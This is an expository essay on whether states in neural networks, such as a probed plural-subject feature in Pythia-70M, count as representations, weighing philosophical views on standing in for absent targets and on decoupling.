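# Must representations track absent things? Decoupling and probed features in neural networks

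## What does it mean to say that a neural network represents something?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an inner state that is about something and that a system uses because of what it is about. For example, a person's memory of where they parked their car is a brain state that is about the car's location and guides their walk back to it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use the same word for the patterns of numbers inside a network as it processes text or images, but it isn't obvious that they mean the same thing by it. Many philosophers hold that a state represents a thing only if it can stand in for that thing when the thing is absent. Others think a state can represent a thing even if it only ever responds to that thing when it is present.

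Subject-verb agreement in English is a simple example. Given the words "The men in the park", a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text) gives "are" a higher probability than "is". With "man" in place of "men", "is" becomes more likely. Researchers can record the numbers the model computes between input and prediction, and train a probe (a small classifier) to tell from them whether the subject is singular or plural. Such probes did well in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which studied an older type of language model, and they have since done well in other groups' work on newer ones.

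The model may represent the subject as plural, or it may only react to a plural noun, roughly as skin reacts to sunlight. In most current language models, the word "men" is still in the input when the model produces the verb. A sceptic can therefore say that the noun caused some activations, which caused the verb, and that nothing in between had to stand in for the noun.

### Vehicle, content and target

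*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, uses "internal state" for any measured state of a system, whether or not it represents anything. This report uses "inner state" in the same way to refer to the numbers.

If an inner state represents something, it has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, and the content is what that item represents. *Problems of representation I* (Ryder, 2009) illustrates the difference with a bust of Julius Caesar. The vehicle is a shaped slab of marble, and the written name "Julius Caesar" is a different vehicle that represents the same man. In the grammar case, the vehicle would be a pattern of numbers, which is not itself plural, and the content would be something like "the subject is plural".

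People who study the insides of networks often confuse a vehicle with the property it represents, because they use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the distinction for AI researchers, cites a well-known paper on image models in which features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes things in the picture, such as the heads of dogs. If "feature" means the property, then plurality is the feature, and the numbers that carry it are the vehicle.

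The target of a state is the thing it is supposed to represent, and this can differ from the state's content. For example, a map may show a bridge that fell down last year. The map's target is the river as it is now, but its content includes a bridge, and this mismatch makes the map wrong.

Targets also differ from current input, the signals reaching a system right now. A candle held under a wall thermostat will shut off the heating in a cold room, because the thermostat's input is the heat at the device, while its target is the temperature of the room. A language model's current input is a string of words or pieces of words. Its states might have targets in that string, such as the grammatical number of a noun, or, more ambitiously, in the world the string describes, such as some men in a park.

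### A thermostat and a map

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms, and at a set temperature the bend breaks the circuit that runs the heating. The strip's shape reliably indicates the temperature and controls the boiler. But the surrounding air determines that shape at every moment, so the strip cannot store yesterday's temperature or adjust in advance for tonight's. A state like this, which some condition reliably switches on, is a detector, which some authors call a receptor.

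Someone planning a drive across Toronto at a kitchen table can't see the streets, and no signal from them reaches the kitchen. A street map guides the choice of route in place of the streets, which makes it a stand-in. Ryder draws the same contrast with living things. A sunflower needs no stand-in for the sun, since the sun itself can cause the turning. An animal's distant lair cannot act on the animal that way, so if the lair seems to affect what the animal does, something inside the animal has to stand in for it.

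Even very exact resemblance to a target isn't enough for representation. Ryder imagines a city dweller who hates buildings and trims a hedge until it precisely blocks out the skyline. The hedge now has the skyline's outline, but it is hardly a map of downtown. It becomes a much better candidate once somebody uses it to pick out the tallest tower to visit.

Some philosophers, following work by John Haugeland and Andy Clark in the 1990s, reserve the word "representation" for states that, like the map, can stand in for something absent. Scientists often use the word more broadly. Ryder notes that neuroscientists often speak of a representation wherever they find a neural detector for some stimulus, even a very simple detector. For example, they say that cells in the retina represent the arrival of several photons at one spot.

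The plural case can be read either way. The model may work like a thermostat, with a plural noun switching on a state that triggers a plural verb. Or the state may carry the information that the noun was plural, and could control the verb even when the noun is no longer available.

### What a linear probe does

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Pythia-70M cuts a text into tokens (whole words or fragments) and assigns each token a list of 512 numbers. The lists then pass through six layers, each of which adds something to them. Part of every layer also copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how a fact about "men" can reach the position of "park", where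 the model has to produce the next word.

Training determines what the 512 numbers mean; nobody decides it in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single number often responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. Examining the numbers one at a time therefore tends to reveal little, so a probe takes all of them as input.

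To build one for plurality, a researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects and runs each through the model, whose own weights stay fixed. For each sentence the researcher saves the list of activations, h, at some chosen layer and token, along with a label y, which is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. A linear probe then turns h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

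Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h. The product w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a number p between 0 and 1. p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the subject is plural, and a value above 0.5 counts as the answer "plural".

Suppose there are only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights are w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) with b = −1. Then w · h = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and adding b gives 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the probe gives "plural" a probability of about 0.73.

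The researcher fits the weights to the labelled examples. The loss for each sentence is −log p if the subject is plural and −log(1 − p) if it is singular. With p = 0.73, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 0.31 in the plural case and 1.31 in the singular case, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. The simplest procedure starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)h from w and the same multiple of (p − y) from b. If the subject is plural, p − y is negative, so the step moves w in the direction of h and similar activations will score higher next time. Once the loss stops falling, the researcher tests the probe on sentences not used in training.

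Published versions differ in small ways. For instance, *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the training sentences.

Geometrically, a list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the trained w picks out a direction in that space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses probe weights this way, with w · h measuring how far each activation lies along that direction. If a linear probe for plurality succeeds, the activations for plural and singular sentences mostly lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Because the probe can only weight and add, it can do only limited computation itself, but its score still needs controls before anyone relies on it.

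### How much the probe's output tells

Accuracy is a rough measure of what a probe has found, and information theory offers a finer one. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses smoke and fire: seeing smoke makes fire less of an open question, so smoke can serve as a proxy when someone has to decide whether to send firefighters. In symbols,

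I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at finding out its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

Let X be the number of the subject, in a set of sentences of which half are singular and half plural. Before anyone looks at the probe, the uncertainty is that of a fair coin, so H(X) = 1 bit. Let Y be the probe's answer, and suppose that it errs on 10% of the singular sentences and 10% of the plural ones. Whichever answer it gives, that answer is then right with probability 0.9. The uncertainty left over is

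H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits of the 1 bit available. A probe that is right nine times in ten has recovered only a little over half of what there was to know. The activations must carry at least this much information about plurality, since the probe had nothing else to go on, and they may well carry more that this probe missed.

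All of this is only correlation. The calculation uses only how often certain answers and certain sentences occur together. Activations carry exactly as much information about nouns as nouns carry about activations, but nobody thinks that the word "men" represents the state of Pythia-70M. Yetman points out that this symmetry would be a problem for anyone who took representation to be just information.

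A correlation may also depend on something other than the intended target. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used 29,985 sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Always guessing the more common answer is correct for 66.9% of their test sentences. Guessing from the last word before the verb, ignoring the subject, is correct for 84.7%, presumably because that word is often the misleading noun, whose number is the opposite of the subject's. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting which word comes just before the verb.

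A high score also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses what the probe found. Barez and colleagues mention that earlier layers may compute information that later layers never use. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar when they broke Pythia-70M's activations down into recurring components. Only some of the components that marked plural nouns had any effect on the verb.

Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes on the upper layer's hidden state were right about 90% of the time on sentences where the model went on to favour the correct verb, but only 62% of the time where it favoured the wrong one. This correlation suggests that the model's choice of verb depended on the state the probe was reading, but it could also arise if hard sentences separately caused errors in both the probe and the model.

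### Why the word matters

Baker and colleagues describe the loosest usage, common in machine learning, on which any inner state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate then represents how excited they are, and every hidden layer of a network represents the network's input. The activations trivially represent plurality in this sense, because the network computes them from a sentence with a plural subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that machine-learning authors sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activations a representation. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who thinks that once every causal go-between counts as a representation, the theory that minds work by representing things has become "an utterly vacuous outlook".

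Baker and colleagues rightly defend the loose usage as useful for comparing the mathematical properties of different networks without arguing over words. But it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. They describe someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry just as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses.

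Philosophers mostly use the word "represents" to explain behaviour, which is a more demanding use of the word. Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for an inner state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour towards the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map that is useful only for soaking up spilled milk would not meet these conditions. If the plural state does meet them, then saying that the model represents the subject as plural helps to explain why it produces the right verb after many different sentences.

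There is decent evidence that it passes. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural components from Pythia-70M's activations for a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs. They got similar results in two much larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Hao (2023) had already shown, in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, that changing a linear encoding of number in BERT, an earlier language model, predictably changes its verbs.

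But Yetman's conditions do not require that the state ever operate without its target. The thermostat's strip arguably meets all four: it carries information about the temperature, the device exploits that information, the room stays warm as a result, and the bending produces this effect. If we accept that the strip represents the temperature, we can say the same of the plural state on these conditions alone. Rejecting that conclusion as absurd requires a further condition, and the obvious candidate is the ability to stand in for something absent. Experiments that change the verb while the noun is still in the input cannot show whether the plural state meets this condition.

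## Why require a representation to stand in for something absent?

If a representation has to be able to stand in for something absent, then the strip in a thermostat does not represent the temperature. The best-known statement of this requirement is in John Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera" (1991). One of his examples, like Ryder's sunflower, is a plant that follows the sun. In a passage that a reader quotes in *representing plants* (2017), a discussion on a philosophy blog, Haugeland writes that such plants "needn't represent it or its position". But if the relevant features of the world are sometimes missing, a substitute may take their place and have "the power to guide behavior in their stead". Haugeland calls the substitute a representation, and he calls the thing it replaces its content. (Most later authors would call that thing the target.)

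### Haugeland's three conditions

Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, sets out the account as three conditions on a whole system:

1. The system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does this by having something else that stands in for the missing thing.
3. The stand-in is part of a general representational scheme.

"Not reliably present" is a weaker condition than "absent". A taxi driver's memory of a street can meet the weaker condition even while the driver is looking at the street, because the driver also has to plan routes along it from elsewhere. The thermostat doesn't meet it, because it only has to respond to the air around it.

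The second condition excludes some ways of coping with absent things. Someone who carries an umbrella every day is ready for rain that hasn't started, but nothing in that person has to stand in for the rain.

In the third condition, a scheme is a family of possible stand-ins whose differences correspond to differences in what they stand in for. If you redraw one line on a street map, you get a map of a slightly different city, which a driver could follow in the same way. A knot in a handkerchief may remind someone of a dental appointment, but a bigger knot doesn't indicate a later appointment. Facchin complains that this condition is circular because it uses "representational" to explain representation. The wording is circular, but the map example explains the idea without that word. The plural state in Pythia-70M arguably belongs to a very small scheme, with singular as the only alternative.

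Real plants complicate Haugeland's example. Young sunflowers turn back to face east during the night, hours before any sunlight could guide them. An internal daily clock controls the movement, and its states match the times of day. By Haugeland's conditions, the clock seems to stand in for the sun. Morgan, a philosopher at Rutgers, argues that inner structures of this general kind occur in plants, and that even if they are representations, they aren't distinctively mental ones. Haugeland could accept this, since he was defining representation, not minds. But then a neural network could meet all three of his conditions without having a mind.

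### Keeping track after losing contact

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, was more interested in what happens when a system loses contact with its target. *The middle distance* (Keer 2019) collects the examples from Smith's difficult book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996).

Smith imagines a "super-sunflower" that grows among California redwoods. In his story, an ordinary sunflower stops or droops when the sun goes behind a tree and has to catch up later. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute, roughly as fast as the sun appears to move. If a trunk hides the sun for 40 minutes, the ordinary flower ends up 10 degrees behind, while the super-sunflower still points at the sun. Smith calls this "non-effective tracking", meaning tracking without causal contact, and regards it as "the forerunner of semantics".

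Another of his examples is a code for catching errors in computer memory. Suppose a machine stores a 32-bit word containing 19 ones, and stores the number 19 in a separate six-bit code. If a cosmic ray flips one bit of the word, the word will contain 18 or 20 ones while the code still reads 19, and the mismatch reveals the error. The code has to match the original word, but if it changed every time the word did, it could never reveal an error.

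These cases occupy what Smith calls the middle distance, between rigid connection and no connection. He compares our world with two imaginary ones. In one, everything is a gear that meshes with other gears without slipping, so nothing can change unless everything changes. In the other, particles drift through empty space and never interact. Neither world could contain representations. Ours has some slack, which lets us rearrange a representation without moving what it represents. For example, a planner can try five sites for a bridge on paper in a minute, but the same slack also allows the drawing to be wrong.

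Smith doesn't think the super-sunflower has full-blown representations. In a passage that Keer quotes, he writes that systems like it "compensate" for the separation but do not yet "exploit" it. Keer found this hard to interpret, and a commenter on her post suggested an example. Someone who sees fish in a stream can walk away, fetch a rod and net, ask a friend to heat a pan, and come back to catch them. The super-sunflower only continues the movement it would have made in full sun, whereas the angler does things that would make no sense as responses to a fish in view.

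In *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a critical review of the book, Toribio (1999) objects that Smith breaks his own strict rule, which was to explain how the world comes to divide into subjects and objects without assuming any such division at the start. The examples are useful regardless, because they take a flower and a sun for granted. But they don't explain how an animal or a machine could keep up this sort of tracking for more complicated targets. Clark and Rick Grush later proposed that inner models called emulators could do this.

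### A governor and some robots

The requirement became attractive partly because some machines seemed to work well without representations. The most famous is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. An engine in a mill should run at a steady speed even when the steam pressure and the load change. Watt's engine turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and the arms rose, which partly closed the steam valve and slowed the engine. When the engine slowed too much, the arms fell and the valve opened again.

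In a 1995 article, the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computer that does the same job. The computer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. It would store a number for the speed and do arithmetic with it. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

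Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gear ratio, so nω is the speed of the spindle. l is the length of each arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term pushes the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their movement.

At a constant speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Suppose the arms are 0.4 metres long and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, or about 67 turns a minute. Then cos θ = 9.8/(0.4 × 49) = 0.5, and the arms hang at 60 degrees. At 6 radians per second the angle is about 47 degrees. An observer could therefore work out the speed from the angle of the arms, as long as the speed is steady.

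But the speed at a given moment determines how the arms accelerate, not where they are. If a loom stops and the engine suddenly runs faster, the arms stay near their old angle for a moment. Meanwhile, their angle sets the valve, which affects the speed. Van Gelder concluded that the arms and the engine continuously influence each other in a way too subtle for the word "represents" to capture.

William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that the angle does carry information about the speed, and that this is why it is useful for controlling the valve. He has a point. On his reading, the angle can even misrepresent the speed briefly, because the arms lag behind the engine. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post by a blogger who had earlier written very favourably about van Gelder's argument, admits that Bechtel may have been convincing on part of it. Still,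 the equations for the arms and the engine already predict what both will do, and it's hard to see what calling the angle a representation would add. Haugeland's first condition gives a principled reason to agree with van Gelder, since the engine's speed acts on the arms at every moment.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar case with working robots around 1990. One of them ran several layers of control at the same time. The lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could sense. No layer built a map for the others to consult. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something.

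Some philosophers concluded that all cognition might work like this. They thought the notion of inner representation was a mistake and that cognitive scientists could drop it entirely.

### The argument from representation-hunger

Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that these machines had only faced one kind of problem. They called other problems "representation-hungry" because an agent has to deal with something absent or abstract to solve them. As Facchin explains their terms, an absent target sends the agent no signal it could rely on. Examples are tomorrow's coffee, things that don't exist, and numbers. An abstract target does send signals, but they have no simple physical feature in common. For example, a ring, a robe and a staff may all belong to the pope, but they don't look alike.

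Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and other animals often behave successfully towards things that are absent, non-existent or abstract.
2. In these cases, the target sends no signal that could guide the behaviour directly.
3. The rest of the surroundings does not supply the missing information either.
4. So the information must come from inside the agent, and the most plausible explanation is that inner states stand in for the target.
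5. The governor and Brooks's robots only perform tasks for which a suitable signal is available throughout.
6. So their success does not show that cognition in general works without representations.

Clark and Toribio left the third premise unstated, and Facchin made it explicit. Their example comes from macaques. A high-ranking female's support can decide a fight, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques often avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Clark and Toribio thought a good explanation of this behavior would probably have to mention stored knowledge of past grooming and of the social hierarchy. They allowed that somebody might find an explanation without representations, but said that nobody had done so yet.

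### Does absence make any difference?

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), deny that the absence of a target gives any special reason to believe in representations. They imagine a woman who walks around a sideboard in her hallway every day. One day someone removes the sideboard, but the lights are off and she walks the same curve. The same process is going on inside her, so if it involved no representation of the sideboard before, it would be odd to say that it acquired one when the sideboard was removed.

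This example doesn't show much about the cases that interested Clark and Toribio. The macaque's behaviour fits something that happened earlier, and that fit needs explaining, whereas the woman's behaviour no longer fits anything in the hallway. Degenaar and Myin anticipate this kind of objection and move on to mental imagery, which normally concerns absent things.

On some theories, seeing is an activity rather than the building of an inner picture. To see a red patch is to explore it with movements of the eyes and head, each of which changes the incoming light in a characteristic way. Imagining the patch could then involve partly re-enacting that exploration. Some evidence supports this. People who imagine an object tend to make eye movements like those they would make when looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the mental image. Degenaar and Myin conclude that if seeing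 needs no representations, imagining needs none either, so the ability to consider absent things does not settle whether cognition requires representations.

The best reply is that an imagined object isn't there to guide the activity. On these theories, seeing needs no inner picture because the object itself determines what each eye movement reveals. When someone imagines the object, something in the person has to make the routine continue in a way that suits that particular object, and that sounds a lot like a stand-in. The eye-movement evidence doesn't settle whether people use an inner picture, since someone consulting one might move their eyes in the same way.

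But Degenaar and Myin are right that removing a target doesn't change what kind of state was there before. So if absence matters, it matters as a test of what the state could already do. If a state keeps guiding behaviour properly after its target has gone, it must have had the capacity to do so while the target was present.

Degenaar and Myin have a stronger objection to the part of the argument about abstract things. Clark had suggested that a system must first turn many different signals into one inner state, which then represents what they have in common. Degenaar and Myin point out that a small piece of iron will move if you push it, blow on it or hold a magnet near it. These different causes have a common effect, but the iron's movement doesn't represent them. Clark could answer that later processing has to use the common state, and nothing uses the iron's movement in that way. This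 answer seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how the state is used rather than on the variety of the signals.

### Is the conclusion built into the description?

Farid Zahnoun, a philosopher who also doubts that cognition needs inner representations, thinks the argument confuses what has to be explained with what explains it. A person's plan for a holiday is about something absent, but it doesn't follow that the plan results from an inner item that is also about the holiday. Zahnoun suspects that much of the argument's appeal comes from the old idea that causes resemble their effects.

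Degenaar and Myin describe a related trick, which is to stipulate that any ability to deal with absent things is representational, and then that any inner state involved in such an ability is a representation. No discovery about the brain could count against these stipulations. The inner states also couldn't explain why the ability is representational, because they would count as representations only by being involved in it.

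Clark and Toribio can avoid the problem if they describe the behaviour in neutral terms. Suppose that a macaque avoids a rival only if it has seen the rival groom a powerful female. This description doesn't mention memory, knowledge or aboutness, but it leaves unexplained how a past event can affect what the monkey does now. An inner stand-in is one hypothesis, and it could be false. Facchin describes another explanation, in which closely affiliated monkeys tend to stay near each other and dominant ones give obvious signals. Seeing the rival beside the powerful female might then be enough to make the macaque avoid it. Experimenters could test this by presenting the rival alone, with no current signs of its alliance.

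Something can fit the neutral description without being a representation. A bruise, for example, outlasts the blow that caused it and may make someone limp, but it does not stand in for the blow. The trace in the macaque is a better candidate because it leads the monkey to treat the rival in a way that suits what the rival did. Even so, the argument from representation-hunger does not explain why a trace that leads to suitable behavior should count as having content.

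### When the surroundings supply the information

Facchin argues that the challenge never arises. He disputes the third premise, that the surroundings do not supply the information that an absent or abstract target fails to supply. In his example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral for the first time. The cathedral is about 60 kilometres away by his estimate and sends her no signal. She has no mental map of the city because she has never been there. But she gets there easily by following signs, checking her phone, asking people for directions and looking at the map in the metro station.

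He gives many similar examples. Expert bartenders line up differently shaped glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, so they don't have to remember it. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have already searched. Simple robots without memory have learned to find their way through T-shaped mazes by using their position relative to the walls to keep track of which way to turn.

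These examples show that an absent target is poor evidence for an inner stand-in until someone has checked what else the agent could be using. Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, had already moved some way towards this view, and wrote that he found his earlier argument less compelling than he once did. He thought it had failed to distinguish thinking about something absent from thinking without the support of anything present. Someone designing a barn door, for example, is thinking about a door that doesn't exist yet, but can lay a small stick on a drawing to see where a strut should go.

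The drawing is a stand-in, so Clark's examples fit the idea that dealing with absent things takes stand-ins. They only show that a stand-in can be outside the head. Using a stand-in can also be hard. Clark describes experiments by the psychologist Judy DeLoache, in which children aged two to three watched her team hide a toy in a model of a room and then had to find a real toy in the same place in the real room. The children did better with a flat picture than with a realistic model, and putting the model behind glass also helped. DeLoache explained that a child who finds the model interesting to play with has more trouble treating it as a symbol.

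The more serious problem is that Facchin argues only that surroundings are informative in general. The philosophers whom Clark and Toribio were answering hold that no cognition involves representations, and a few cases in which the surroundings don't help would be enough to refute that view. Facchin acknowledges that dreaming is such a case but sets it aside as exceptional. He adds that he doesn't need to explain every case because he isn't trying to prove that there are no representations. But anyone who is trying to prove that still has to explain dreams, and memories that come back with nothing around to prompt them. Benedetta's metro ride raises the same problem, because she has to count three stops and can no longer see the first two when she reaches the third.

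Plans that take weeks or months are another difficulty. In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser argues that planning would require representations even if thinking about absent and abstract things did not. A drawing can help someone work out how to build a barn door, but it is harder to see how their surroundings alone could explain why they order the wood in March, keep a weekend free in May, and give up the project when they sell the barn.

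Facchin's second argument grants the disputed premise. Most scientists who believe in representations think that ordinary vision is difficult in the relevant sense. A ball casts the same image on the retina as a ball of twice the size at twice the distance, so the image doesn't determine what is out there. They also think that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to control fast movements, which makes the limb's current position effectively absent. Seeing and moving are therefore representation-hungry by their own standards. But Clark and Toribio conceded that simple robots can see and move without representations, so the challenge has already been met many times.

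This shows that the category of abstract targets is too broad to be useful. Facchin's example of a very simple neural network supports the same point. Terrence Sejnowski and Paul Gorman trained it in 1988 to distinguish underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, and it succeeded even though the echoes have no obvious distinguishing mark. It had no layer between its input and its output, so no intermediate activations could have represented the difference. But the echo was present throughout, so the example is little help with absent targets. A robot with fast enough sensors doesn't face the brain's problem with delays in controlling movement, so its success doesn't show how to solve that problem without a stand-in.

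The argument from representation-hunger is decent evidence that some human and animal cognition uses inner stand-ins. It is weak where the target is merely abstract or where the surroundings could guide the behavior without a stand-in.

### Two different claims

The dispute is about whether dealing with absent things requires representations. This claim neither implies nor follows from its converse, that representations require dealing with absent things, although people often treat the dispute as settling both. Reading at night requires a lamp, for example, but a lamp is still a lamp during the day.

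Someone could accept that macaques need inner representations of past events and also hold, with Bechtel, that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed. Someone else could think that wasps and bartenders deal with absent things without inner representations, but still insist that nothing counts as a representation unless it can stand in for something absent. Clark and Toribio defended a cautious version of the claim that absent targets require representations. Their critics attacked that claim, but even if their criticisms succeed, they don't show that a thermostat represents the temperature.

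Haugeland writes only that a plant "needn't" represent a sun that is always there to guide it, which leaves open that it might. The stronger claim attributed to him, that such a plant doesn't represent the sun, comes from reading his three conditions as a definition, so that any system that fails one of them has no representations.

The case for the stronger claim comes mostly from the example of the governor. We should say that a state represents something only if this helps explain what the system does. While the engine's speed is acting on the governor's arms, the physical interaction explains everything, so saying that the arms represent the speed adds nothing to the explanation. Describing a state as a representation becomes useful only when its target is absent.

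As it stands, this argument would rule out memories as well as representations in thermostats, since there is presumably also a complete physical explanation of what happens in the brain of someone walking back to a parked car. Defenders of the requirement need to say that something else calls for explanation, such as why the behaviour fits its target. Continuous contact with the engine explains why the valve's setting suits the engine's speed. The walker has no such contact with a car three streets away, so explaining why they turn left towards it requires something in the walker that stands in for the car's location.

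That is a better argument, but it assumes that contact is enough to explain the fit whenever the target is present. This is plausible for a governor, where one quantity pushes directly on another. It is less obvious for a system that has to identify its target from varied signals, and William Ramsey's attack on detectors, among others, depends on such cases. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, the noun was in the input throughout, so the relevant question is whether contact with the word "men" already explains why the model then produces "are", not whether absent targets require representations.

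## What has to be separable from what?

Many philosophers say that a representation has to be "decoupled" from something, but they disagree about what. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, collects six versions of the idea and thinks that most philosophers haven't noticed how many there are:

- Tyler Burge and Nico Orlandi separate the stimulus from an inner state. You can see a table as square from many angles, and you can picture it after someone has taken it away.
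- Kim Sterelny separates the stimulus from action. A monkey that sees an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just stay alert.
- Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein separate the state of the world from action. For example, you keep your weight off a painful ankle whether you have sprained it or broken it.
- Rick Grush separates a controller from the real environment. Whatever controls your arm might practise on an inner model of the arm.
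- Carolyn Price separates a behaviour from its function. Raising your arm may be a greeting on one occasion and a way to shade your eyes on another.
- Ansgar Beckermann and Ward herself separate an inner state from behaviour. The intention to buy milk may take you to the corner shop or to the supermarket.

Ward points out that these versions don't conflict if they apply to different kinds of representation. But they are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a monkey that can react in three ways to an eagle overhead may still be unable to think about eagles when none are present.

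### Several responses to the same thing

Sterelny wanted to explain how beliefs could have evolved. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny starts with a "detection system", which links one signal to one response. For example, a cockroach has hairs that register gusts of air, and a gust makes it run. Such systems need few resources but are easy to exploit. Some predators imitate the flashes of a firefly's potential mate and eat the fireflies that come looking.

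Evolution can improve a detection system in two ways. It can add signals, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. For example, cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Evolution can also add responses, which Sterelny calls response breadth. An animal with both has what he calls a decoupled representation, an inner state that tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

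Response breadth depends on how finely we describe the inner state. Papineau (2004) explains in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that the monkey may really have separate states for an eagle far away, an eagle in the middle distance and an eagle about to strike, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny knew of this problem and replied that at least the general state "eagle" isn't tied to one response. Papineau prefers to test whether the response changes with what the animal wants. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Frogs seem to fail this test. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape from threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities without the others.

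Papineau's test is better because the eagle's distance is part of what the monkey sees, whereas hunger is not part of what an animal sees in a tree. But the tree is visible in both cases, so an animal could pass without having a stand-in for an absent tree. It is also unclear how much Sterelny's definition excludes. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that, properly understood, it applies to multicellular animals everywhere, though Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny.

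### States that direct action

Most of this literature is about states that carry information about the world. Ward instead asks which directive states are representations. Directive states shape what a system does, and they include intentions and the neural signals that move muscles.

Ward adapts the question from William Ramsey, who asked in 2007 what job a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. Ramsey thought a mere detector doesn't do enough, and Ward thinks the same of what she calls a trigger, a state that reliably brings about one behaviour. When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. We can explain this completely without saying that the firing represents a command to contract.

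Requiring the target to be absent wouldn't distinguish triggers from representations, because whatever a directive state brings about is still in the future when the state becomes active. This is as true of a motoneuron as of an intention. Ward therefore counts a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours.

Her main example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements. When this state is active, the monkey grasps an object. Its movements vary with how slippery or awkwardly shaped the object is, where the hand starts, and whether a finger is injured, but it ends up holding the object. If we say that the state represents grasping, we can explain why such different movements have the same result.

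Ward adds that small changes to the state must produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep an animal balanced while it throws a ball, but they contribute in the same way to many other actions, so they do not represent throwing.

On this account, Watt's governor has no directive representations either. The angle of its arms controls the steam valve, but it can do so only through one mechanical linkage. (Whether the angle represents the engine's speed is a separate question, because that is about information coming in.)

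On one reading, Price's test is whether a behaviour serves different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that this ignores what happens inside the system. A bacterium's tail may drive it towards food at one time and away from danger at another, so the same movement has two functions however simple the bacterium is inside. The objection seems decisive against that reading, but Ward acknowledges that other passages in Price come close to her own view.

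Ward's account has its own problem of how to count behaviours. A motoneuron releases its chemical signal at many places on the muscle, and someone could call the release at each place a different way of causing the contraction. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and someone could call these different behaviours too. Ward suggests two replies. One is that the purpose of an explanation settles which differences matter, but then a state might be a representation for one group of researchers and not for another. The other is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different. Ward admits that this could be circular.

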